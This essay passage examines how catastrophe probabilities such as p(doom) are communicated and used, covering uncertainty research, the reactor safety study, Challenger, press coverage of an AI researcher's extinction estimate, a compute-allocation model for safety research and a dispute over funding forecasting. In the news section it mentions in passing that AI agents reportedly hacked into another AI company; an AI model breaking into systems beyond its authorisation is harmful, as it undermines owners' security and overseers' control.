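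These figures described the present, but Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* that people react to forecasts in mostly the same way. In a survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range around a Covid hospitalisation rate slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in its source. A second experiment, with 2,309 people in the UK, included projections of future deaths, and the effect of a range was again very small. Earlier studies had more mixed results. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, but 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite.

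This is good news for a statistics office, but less clearly so for anyone publishing a p(doom). When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, readers' sense of how uncertain the number was hardly changed. The unemployment range extended about 5% either side of the estimate, whereas the upper quartile of the AI experts' forecasts in the 2022 extinction tournament was 48 times the lower. Readers should trust the middle of such a wide range much less than they trust an unemployment figure, and these experiments give little reason to think they would. A forecaster who publishes a very wide range should probably also explain in words that the evidence doesn't support a narrower one, even if this reduces trust somewhat.

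### What words and rounding cost

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought that a plan to overthrow Fidel Castro with a force of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of success. They told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The officer who wrote the report expected people to take the phrase as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and approved the Bay of Pigs invasion. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) uses the case to show that vague language can also make a plan look better than the evidence warrants.

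Defining probability words in advance helps readers less than one might hope. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. The answers overlapped with the official definitions by 32% on average when people saw only the words, and by 66% when the official range followed each phrase in brackets. Linking to a table of definitions did not clearly improve the overlap. In an earlier study of climate reports, people clicked on such a link only one time in eight.

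Experts disagree about these words too. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, including one who took it to mean 8%. Words are especially unreliable for small risks. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 health studies, found that people took "rare" to mean 10% on average. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* concludes from several studies that people overestimate low probabilities when they are expressed in words. If an AI company calls a catastrophe "very unlikely" and means one in 10,000, many readers may imagine something closer to one in ten.

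Numbers help only if the differences between them mean something. To test this, Friedman, Baker and colleagues took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made about world politics between 2011 and 2015. They sorted the forecasts into a few broad categories, replaced each with its category's midpoint, and checked how much worse the Brier scores became. If 63% and 70% were only different ways of saying "probably", the rounding would not have worsened the scores. The table shows the average increase in Brier score.

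| Forecasters | Seven official US phrases | Three confidence levels | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.8% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' losses from rounding look very large partly because their scores were so close to zero. If someone gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to about 17%, the middle of the lowest third, raises the score to 0.028, which is about 70 times as high but still good. Even so, the best forecasters were making distinctions that broad categories would have discarded.

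The results were different for very low and very high probabilities, which matter most for extinction. When the researchers rounded forecasts to the middle of seven equal categories, all forecasts below about 14% became 7%. This made the superforecasters much less accurate but slightly improved the median result for forecasters as a whole, so most people's choice between 1% and 7% apparently carried little information. Both groups' medians for extinction caused by AI in the 2022 tournament would fall in that lowest category. People made the political forecasts an average of only 76 days before the question closed, and nobody knows whether even superforecasters can make such fine distinctions about 2100.

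The 2017 experiments also found a drawback to numbers, but it affected the people making the estimates. The 208 officials and 1,561 members of the public estimated the probabilities of 35 statements about world affairs, such as that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Officials who answered in percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, because they more often gave answers close to 0% or 100%. The gap shrank to 6–8% when the researchers interpreted the phrases differently, and there was no significant gap among the better-performing half of respondents.

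The two findings are compatible because practised forecasters lose information when they have to round, while beginners become overconfident when they can give more precise numbers. Training may help. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 national security officials. Most people who state a p(doom) have never had their forecasts scored, so they are probably more like the beginners.

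### Anchoring on earlier figures

In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25% for those who had seen 10 and 45% for those who had seen 65. A similar effect appeared among professionals in a 2006 study by Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, in which German lawyers and judges rolled loaded dice before sentencing an imaginary shoplifter. Those who rolled a three chose about five months on average, and those who rolled a nine chose about eight.

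Anchoring should be stronger when people know little about a subject, as with p(doom). It may help explain the 600,000-fold gap between two surveys of the public's estimates. But published figures do not always act as anchors. Wintle and colleagues asked people what phrases such as "unlikely" meant to them personally, after only some of them had seen the official ranges. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

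It is also reasonable to move towards the estimate of someone who knows more than you do. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable". If other people say 10% too, you can't tell from the estimates alone whether they learned something from him or merely deferred to him.

### The reactor study and its summary

In the 1970s the United States had a few dozen commercial nuclear reactors and no record of serious accidents from which to calculate the risk. In October 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published an estimate, the *Reactor Safety Study*. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, had listed the ways a reactor's safety systems could fail, estimated the probability of each failure, and combined the probabilities. The study put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

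Few people read the study's technical volumes, but its executive summary had a memorable comparison. It estimated that the chance of 100 reactors causing an accident that killed 1,000 or more people was about one in a million each year, roughly the same as the chance of a meteorite doing so. The comparison counted only early deaths, although the study had also estimated later deaths from cancer.

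The Commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In September 1978 the group concluded that the method was sound and that regulators should use it more. But it couldn't tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and thought their margins of error were "greatly understated". It also said that the executive summary described the study poorly and had lent itself to misuse. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the overall risk estimate reliable.

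About ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency supply, and much of the core melted. The study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated. The presidential commission on the accident noted that American plants had by then run for more than 400 reactor-years, long enough that, based on the study's figures, people should have expected such an accident.

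The study did much worse on the probability that an accident would lead to a meltdown. Its estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year implied about a 2% chance of a meltdown in 400 reactor-years. A single accident can't prove that the estimate was too low, but it supports Lewis's complaint about the margins of error. The ranking of dangers was more useful than the total, and people could have acted on the ranking without believing the comparison with meteorites.

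It is less clear that the summary made anyone careless. The presidential commission found complacency, but traced it to many years of running plants without evidence of harm to the public. Regulators had also focused on large pipe breaks since before the study. After the accident they returned to Rasmussen's method. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked every plant to look for its own weaknesses, and most used some version of the method to do so. In 1995 the agency adopted a policy of using the method more widely, as far as the data allowed.

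### One in 100,000

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Engineers put the chance at roughly one in 100, and managers put it as low as one in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

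The managers did not base their figure on the record of earlier rockets. A range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 rockets in that record had failed, or about one in 25. He allowed for improvements since the early days, and Feynman thought that with great care a rate of one in 100 might be possible. Such calculations might have corrected the managers' figure, but NASA had lost confidence in them during the Apollo programme, partly because of one bad estimate. According to a 1989 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, a contractor had put the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home at less than 5%, and NASA's administrator stopped the work because he feared such numbers could harm the programme. Six of the seven attempted landings then succeeded.

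Years of safe flights can make a reassuring number look better supported than it is. The chance of 24 successful shuttle flights in a row was almost 100% on the managers' figure and about 79% on the engineers', so the shuttle's record before *Challenger* was hardly any evidence for the managers' figure over the engineers'. The disaster was strong evidence for the engineers' figure, because the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was 22% on their figure and 0.025% on the managers'.

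Even the engineers may have been too optimistic. Around the end of the shuttle programme, NASA used what it had since learned to estimate the risk of the early flights. It put the risk at about one in nine for each of the first nine flights and about one in ten for each of the next sixteen. At those rates, NASA had only about a 7% chance of safely completing the 24 flights before the *Challenger* disaster, so either it was very lucky or its later estimates are somewhat too high.

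The managers' number was clearly misleading, but it probably didn't cause the launch. The night before, managers and engineers argued about whether cold weather would stop the rubber seals in the booster rockets from working, which didn't require an overall risk figure. The number may have contributed to a general belief that the shuttle was safe, though the belief could equally have produced the number. Having both estimates also let Feynman show that NASA's managers and engineers disagreed by a factor of 1,000, which would have looked like a small disagreement if the managers had said "very safe" and the engineers "fairly safe".

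The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about how likely one is, for AI developers today as for NASA before *Challenger*. But reactor and shuttle engineers could test valves, seals and engines one at a time. Nobody can yet divide an AI model into parts with known failure rates, so a similar study of AI could get fewer of the details behind its overall estimate right.

### P(doom) in the news

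Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave her p(doom) on a podcast in 2023. She said she was an optimist and leaned towards the lower end, then put it at about 15%. The 15% was easier to fit in a headline than her optimism. Under her, the commission's work on AI dealt with competition, fraud and privacy, and there is no public sign that her estimate influenced it. If it had, she should have given the public a better justification for it.

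Evan Hubinger's estimate attracted much more attention. On 9 September 2026, he posted that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at ">10%", and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. The day before, his colleague Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*).

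Some readers saw a different number from the one Hubinger gave. The headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, changed his "more than 10%" to 10%. His wording could mean 11% or 50%, so the headline made his estimate more exact than it was. The article's summary also added the condition "without proper safeguards", which was not in his post. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* was more careful, explaining that the estimate was Hubinger's own and not Anthropic's, and that he considered the risk from current models low.

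Harford asked in the Financial Times whether exchanging p(doom) estimates was a good way to start a serious conversation about AI or to avoid one. He observed that people often make predictions to get attention, improve their reputation or make small talk, and worried that talk of AI doom distracts from nuclear war, pandemics and financial crises.

Some of the coverage went beyond the number. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* treated Hubinger's admission that there was no plan as more alarming than his estimate, then discussed how companies test their models and why those tests might not be enough. When CBS News asked the UK's AI Security Institute about Coxon's claims, a government spokesperson also talked about testing. But Harford suspected that the timing had helped, because the post came soon after OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Coxon's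 resignation would have been news without any percentage, so it is hard to tell how much the number added.

Hubinger's estimate did make a disagreement visible. Harford reports that AI forecasters in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook project put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Hubinger's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 is more than twice that 5% limit. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it will also have killed a billion people by 2050, so the two estimates can't both be right.

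A low figure can also reassure people too much. A reader who rounds the project's 0.5% for 2030 down to "it won't happen" is ignoring an expected toll of up to five million lives. How much harm that mistake does depends on the decision the reader is making.

### An experiment on people who make decisions about AI

None of these experiments tested people who decide whether to release an AI model, regulate it or fund safety research. Researchers could do so fairly easily by writing a risk assessment for an imaginary model and showing it to government officials, company staff and funders. Some, chosen at random, would read that a serious failure was "unlikely", and the rest would read that it had a 15% chance. The researchers would first have to ask similar people what "unlikely" means to them and choose a matching number, to avoid the problem in the hostage scenario.

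Researchers should also tell half of each group that the estimate came from thousands of realistic tests, and the other half that it came from three people's guesses. Participants would then decide whether to release the model and how much to spend on further testing. Sensible readers should rely on the estimate much less when it is a guess. If people who see words do this and people who see percentages don't, the critics are right about false precision. If the percentage group discounts the guess at least as much as the word group does, the critics are wrong about these decisions.

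The experiment would need about 1,400 people, by the standard formula, to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the groups in how much they discount the guess. That is nearly seven times as many as in the main group of officials in 2017, but fewer than Friedman recruited for his 2025 study. Researchers could try the experiment on the public first, since officials and the public responded similarly in 2017.

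The researchers could test anchoring by showing participants an earlier estimate of either 1% or 20% and telling them that a computer had picked it at random. Any difference between the two groups' own estimates would then be due to anchoring alone, because a random number carries no information about the risk. To test for complacency, they could hide several faults in the assessment and ask experienced reviewers to find them. They would tell half the reviewers that an earlier review had put the risk at 0.1%, and tell the rest 10%. If the first group spent less time looking and found fewer faults, that would be direct evidence that a reassuring number makes people less careful, which neither the reactor nor the shuttle case can provide.

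## Whether rough estimates improve the choice of what to fund

Rough estimates help funders only if they sometimes change a funding choice, and only if the new choice is usually better. If a foundation would have made the same grant anyway, it wasted whatever it spent on the forecast, even if the forecast was accurate and its readers understood it.

### When an estimate is worth paying for

Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two safety programmes (the figures are invented). Programme A does 30 units of good if it works and nothing if it fails. Programme B reliably does 10 units. A does more good on average if its chance of working is above one-third.

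If the foundation's advisers think p is between 0.05 and 0.20, A is worth between 1.5 and 6 units, and the foundation should choose B. The top of that range is four times the bottom, but the foundation has no reason to pay someone to narrow it, because B is the better choice throughout the range.

Now suppose p is 0.35. A is worth 10.5 units on average, slightly more than B, so the foundation would choose A if it had to decide today. If it could find out for certain whether A would work, it would choose A 35% of the time and get 30 units, and otherwise choose B and get 10, for an average of 17. The value of perfect information is the difference between 17 and 10.5, or 6.5 units, which is more than half of what either programme is worth.

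Real advice is less reliable. Suppose a pilot study is right 70% of the time, whether or not A works. A good result would raise the chance that A works from 35% to about 56%, and a bad one would lower it to about 19%. The foundation would choose A after a good result and B after a bad one, and would get 12.95 units on average. The pilot is therefore worth 2.45 units, even though it is wrong 30% of the time.

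The same foundation could lose a lot by trusting a bad forecast. Suppose p is only 0.10, so that A is worth an average of 3 units and B is worth 10. An adviser offers a forecast that the foundation believes is right 95% of the time. If the forecast is favourable, the foundation will put A's chance of working at 68% and switch to A. But if the forecast is no better than a coin toss, it will be favourable half the time, and each time the foundation will give up 10 units for an average of 3. It will lose an average of 3.5 units compared with ignoring the forecast.

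The table shows what the foundation gains or loses on average by following a forecast that it believes is 95% reliable.

| How often the forecast is really right | Gain if p is 0.35 | Gain if p is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| 95% | 5.8 | 1.45 |
| 70% | 2.45 | −1.3 |
| 50% | −0.25 | −3.5 |

A worthless forecast does little damage when p is 0.35, because the two programmes are almost equally good. When p is 0.10, a forecast has to be right about 82% of the time to be worth following. A foundation can therefore use rough estimates with little risk when a choice is close, but it should require a good track record before letting an estimate overturn a clear preference. Forecasts of safety progress don't yet have that record, because only a handful have been scored.

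### Why the best-looking project disappoints

Funders can also trust an estimate too much because it is the highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, imagine a choice between three options that are all really worth zero. Analysts estimate the value of each, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1 and are as likely to be too low as too high. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect it to fall short of its estimate by that amount. The expected shortfall rises to about 1.5 with ten such options and 2.5 with a hundred, so the problem is worse for a foundation comparing many speculative proposals.

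The curse is weaker when some options really are much better than others, because the best option is then more likely to have the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their figures for these cases in 2007 after finding a simulation error, but the pattern was the same. The curse also affects funders who avoid numbers. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse wrong way reductions* (2019) points out that someone who compares charities informally is still uncertain, may still be biased, and picks whichever looks best.

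The remedy is to move each estimate towards what is typical for options of its kind before comparing them, which Smith and Winkler call "disciplined skepticism". Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommended this to donors in its 2011 article *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)*. He compared a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. A beer-rating website he described adjusted for this by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Adding the same ten reviews to each restaurant would give the new one 3.97 stars and the older one 4.70.

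For estimates that don't come from reviews, Karnofsky used a more general formula. If both the errors and the real differences between projects follow a bell curve, the adjusted estimate is

(μ/σ² + x/τ²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

Here x is the original estimate and τ is the standard deviation of its error. The funder's prior, its belief before seeing the estimate, has mean μ and standard deviation σ. Statisticians call the adjustment shrinkage.

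Suppose a typical safety project does 1 unit of good per £1 million, with a standard deviation of 1 (again, the figures are invented). A careful evaluation puts project C at 3 units, with an error of 1, and a quick calculation puts project D at 10 units, with an error of 5. The formula moves C's estimate halfway back to the average, to 2, and D's almost all the way back, to 1.35, so the funder should choose C. If both estimates had been equally rough, D would have stayed ahead, and shrinkage would have mattered only when the funder compared D with something it knew more about, such as malaria nets.

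Karnofsky applied the formula to some donors' argument that preventing human extinction must be the best cause because so much is at stake that almost any chance of success is enough. Suppose your prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, with an error of X. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so the larger claim counts for less.

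The philosopher Toby Ord agreed in the comments that people should shrink their estimates, but objected that a bell curve is the wrong prior for extreme cases like this. A bell curve implies that projects a thousand times better than usual practically don't exist, so you could never conclude from rough evidence that you had found one. Suppose that one safety project in 100 does 1,000 units of good and the others do nothing. An assessor recognises 80% of the great projects but also praises 10% of the useless ones. A praised project then has about a 7.5% chance of being great, so it is worth about 75 units on average. That is far less than 1,000 but much more than the 10 units an average project is worth. If a few research projects produce most of the benefit, as many funders believe, even very rough estimates can be worth having.

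The result depends heavily on the prior, and the right prior is hard to find. Another commenter, David Barry, started from an estimate that one kind of health charity could save a life for about $100. He assumed that this estimate described a charity at the edge of the best 5% and worked out the cost for a typical one. That charity would save a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, and for about $4,500 if they differed by a factor of 10,000.

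Karnofsky concluded that funders can rarely make the adjustment with an explicit formula, because a formula leaves out most of what they know. He preferred to state his intuition openly and let other people challenge it. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post, defended this view as a serious practical objection to explicit calculations. The advice is reasonable for someone who has evaluated hundreds of charities, but a funder of AI safety has less reason to trust its intuition because it has seen few projects through to a known result.

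Funders may be able to get part of the prior from their own estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the co-author of a similar paper, notes that both papers used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can use the whole set of estimates to work out how much the options really differ. In a simple version, a foundation could ask two equally skilled teams to value the same 50 past grants separately. If their errors are independent, the correlation between their answers shows how far to trust either team. With a correlation of 0.2, the foundation should move each estimate four-fifths of the way back to the average. If the teams make the same mistakes, the correlation will be too high and the foundation will trust them too much.

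*Potentially great ways forecasting can improve the longterm* describes a way to give evaluators a track record. Forecasters would predict what later evaluators will say about a project, perhaps five years after it receives funding. They would learn whether their predictions were accurate, though the later evaluations might themselves be wrong. Nobody would evaluate unfunded projects, so the funder would not learn which rejections were mistakes. It could find out by funding a few borderline rejected projects chosen by lottery.

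### A model with guessed inputs

A model built mostly on guesses can still help by showing which guesses affect the decision. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether an AI company that needs more computing power for safety research should take it from its customers or from capability research.

At the start, the imaginary company uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If it keeps that split, its AI will go from automating coding to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophic loss of control during that time. A regulator wants to lower that chance, but it has limited how much service customers can lose and how long any stage of progress can be delayed, which is 12 months at most.

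The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard added up over the whole period. The hazard in any month is

(a + b × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here a is the danger of running a model at its current level, b is the danger of training a better one, and S is the safety knowledge the company has built up. Both a and b change as the models get better. If the company uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, S grows by 0.086 a month, enough to halve the danger in about eight months. Returns diminish, so doubling the safety share to 10% makes S grow only about a fifth faster.

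Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous stage, but it also means running dangerous models for longer and making customers wait for better ones. Halving capability research's share of computing power would delay the end of the period by about four months. Gan finds that the better choice depends on how much of the company's computing power can serve customers once capability research finishes. If it is more than 63.5%, delay harms customers a lot, and it is better to take the extra computing power for safety from them now. If it is less, capability research should give up some of its share too.

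Most of the inputs are guesses. The 75% and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group also thought that stricter safety rules could lower the risk to 40%. Gan treated those rules as a 12-month pause at the start and set the productivity of safety research at a value that would produce the 40%. Gan also assumed that models become ten times better at speeding up research, and that half the danger comes from running models and half from training them. Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario, not as estimates of the real risk.

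Gan then changed the inputs to see how far the 63.5% threshold moved:

| Change to the model | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Initial chance of catastrophe is 25%, 10% or 5% | 63.5% |
| Period lasts 9 months | 60.6% |
| Period lasts 36 months | 60.9% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of computing power | 46.6% |
| Capability research starts with 65% | 97.4% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |
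| Extra service loses value to customers more slowly | 42.9% |
| Extra service loses value to customers faster | 239.9% |

Safety research always keeps at least 5% of computing power, so customers can have at most 95%. A threshold above 95% therefore means capability research should give up computing power no matter how much of it customers could eventually use.

The initial chance of catastrophe doesn't affect the threshold because it multiplies the danger by the same factor whoever gives up the computing power. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 75% could therefore agree about where to find the computing power, but they would still disagree about how much to find. If customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received during the period, and the company does most of the extra safety research early, a 75% risk falls to 51% and a 5% risk falls to 2.6%. A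 regulator deciding whether that reduction justifies the lost service needs to know which starting risk is closer to the truth.

The share of computing power that goes to capability research matters much more to the threshold, and companies could report it. In Gan's model, if that share is above 64%, capability research should give up some computing power whatever happens later. The paper cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its computing budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its computing costs in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that includes free users, internal use and some safety work. An audit could remove most of the uncertainty about the share at far less cost than another attempt to estimate p(doom).

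It is harder to know how quickly extra service loses value to customers. Short-run data on the demand for AI output suggest that this happens much faster than Gan's main model assumes. Under an assumption closer to those data, the threshold is 59,989%. The last four digits don't matter, but the result is a good reason to doubt the main model's conclusion that customers should give up the computing power.

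The advice to do safety research early is more robust, because knowledge gained early reduces all later danger. Under Gan's other assumptions, the ratio of safety research to customer service should fall over time unless safety research becomes more than about three times as productive during the period.

Gan also tested what a regulator would gain by learning more before fixing the shares. The test used 13 versions of how safety research might work, and measured regret as the extra chance of catastrophe compared with what a fully informed regulator could have achieved. When customers can use all the freed computing power, the largest regret was 5.9 percentage points. Finding out whether safety research was unproductive didn't reduce that figure, but finding out whether it also made models more capable reduced it to zero. The information in the test was free and always right, and none of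 the 13 versions made safety research extremely unproductive. Including such a version would have changed some of the answers. Still, the test gives a funder a specific question to investigate, which is whether safety research also makes models more capable.

All of these results depend on Gan's equation for the danger, which nobody has tested against a real loss of control. The model also includes only one company and represents pressure from rivals as a 12-month limit on delay. It is more useful to a regulator for identifying which disagreements affect a choice than for estimating how safe the choice would be.

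### The dispute over funding forecasts

In 2026 Marcus Abramovitch argued in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited money, should stop paying for forecasting. He had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction market, for about a year and had made tens of thousands of dollars betting on another such market. He pointed out that he would gain status if people thought forecasting was useful.

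Abramovitch estimated that the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, a rough figure that he later talked about checking grant by grant, and said the spending had produced no demonstrable gains. A charity that distributes malaria nets can point to about 200,000 lives saved, and animal welfare campaigners to hundreds of millions of hens that no longer live in cages. He could find nothing similar for forecasting, where much of the money had gone to platforms, tournaments and software. He thought people kept funding it because it had become part of the movement's culture. Forecasting is fun, and being right when others are wrong can feel like useful work.

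Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that the institute had advised senior US national security officials, and that its work had informed AI companies' policies on managing more capable models and influenced grants. He couldn't publish most of the details. He also pointed to citations in newspapers and government-backed reports, but these show only that people read the forecasts.

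His best public example came from the 2022 extinction tournament. The forecasters expected AI to reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks within a few years, and their disagreements about AI's effects had little to do with progress on those benchmarks. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, later invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament. The institute heard that the results had played a part in the decision, but we don't know whether the funder would have done the same without them. If the tournament did change the decision, it did so even though its forecasts of benchmark scores were too low and its participants never agreed on the risk of extinction.

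Rosenberg conceded that he had been underwhelmed by how well experts and superforecasters predicted AI progress, and that forecasting research had had far less effect than he had hoped. He was more optimistic about the next few years, partly because AI may make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper.

Rosenberg also declared a conflict of interest, since he runs an organization that depends on this funding. Abramovitch answered that it is hard to convince people of something when their jobs depend on not believing it. Rosenberg's conflict is a reason to check his examples, especially the confidential ones, but it doesn't make them false. Abramovitch has interests too. He works at the AI company Mechanize, makes grants through the Falcon Fund, and spends much of his spare time on animal welfare, which competes with forecasting for some of the same donors.

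Abramovitch's stronger argument is that even if forecasting did some good, the same money might have done more elsewhere. The forecasters' time matters too, because a researcher could predict perfectly when alignment will be solved without bringing the solution any closer. But some forecasting takes very little time or money. In the discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, the organizer of the annual AI survey that did fairly well on 2025 benchmarks wrote that its impact was unclear, but that setting up the 2026 edition had taken only 18 hours. An objection to spending $100 million on forecasting is much weaker when applied to such a small project.

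Rosenberg argued that governments and philanthropists are spending many billions of dollars on AI policy, so it makes sense to spend a very small fraction of that on understanding the problem better. Suppose donors have $5 billion to give away, and forecasts lead them to move a tenth of it to projects that do 20% more good. The improvement would be worth $100 million, enough to pay for everything in Abramovitch's estimate. Such a gain seems possible, but nobody has shown that forecasts have produced one.

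Abramovitch distrusts arguments that multiply a small percentage by a huge sum, because people are bad at estimating small percentages. Karnofsky's formula supports him when the percentage is a guess. But another participant in the dispute, who works on a platform for social science forecasts, pointed out that a funder can look up how much of its money it redirected because of a forecast, and suggested tracking this.

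A forecast can also change a decision for the worse. One reader worried that the institute's advice had weakened AI companies' safety policies, because superforecasters think extinction from AI is so unlikely. Rosenberg replied that the work had mostly been about biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tend to agree. Neither could show publicly whether the policies had improved or worsened.

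### Looking for changed decisions

In *Should forecasting receive more or less EA funding?*, a commenter asked what metric, threshold or examples would show enough impact to justify the funding. Agreeing on this before the next round of grants would help. Without an agreed standard, supporters can count any citation as a success, and critics can dismiss any example as too small.

Before it sees a forecast, a funder could write down what it plans to do and what probability would change its mind. In the example of programmes A and B, it would write "B, unless A has more than a one-in-three chance of working". It would then record what it did after seeing the forecast. If forecasts changed two decisions out of 100, both minor, the funder could stop paying for forecasts without checking whether they were accurate. For confidential work, an independent reviewer could read the documents from before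 and after the forecast. The institute already shows confidential case studies to its own funders, but a review by someone who had never funded it would be more convincing.

The questions would have to be relevant to a real choice. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* suggests asking whether an AI company that builds a model that could help create extremely dangerous weapons will break a promise in its own safety policy. It also suggests asking whether, by the end of 2028, US law will require independent tests before companies release certain AI systems. Someone deciding whether to help companies write voluntary promises or to campaign for a law could use both answers. The first question was hard to write because many of the promises were vague, such as Anthropic's promise to make it "unlikely" that attackers other than governments could steal its models.

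Showing that forecasts improve decisions would take an experiment. Grant-makers could choose between pairs of similar projects, first without a forecast and then with one. Whenever the forecast changed their choice, a coin toss would decide which project to fund. A few years later, evaluators who didn't know about the coin toss would rate the results. If the projects chosen with the forecasts did better, the forecasts improved those decisions. The evaluators might misjudge which research was valuable, but would have no reason to favour either group.

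By the standard sample-size formula, the experiment would need about 350 funding choices changed by forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations, or about 125 to detect one of 0.5. If a foundation made 100 funding choices a year and forecasts changed one in five, it would need more than 17 years to detect the smaller improvement and about six to detect the larger. Several foundations would have to pool their results to get an answer sooner.
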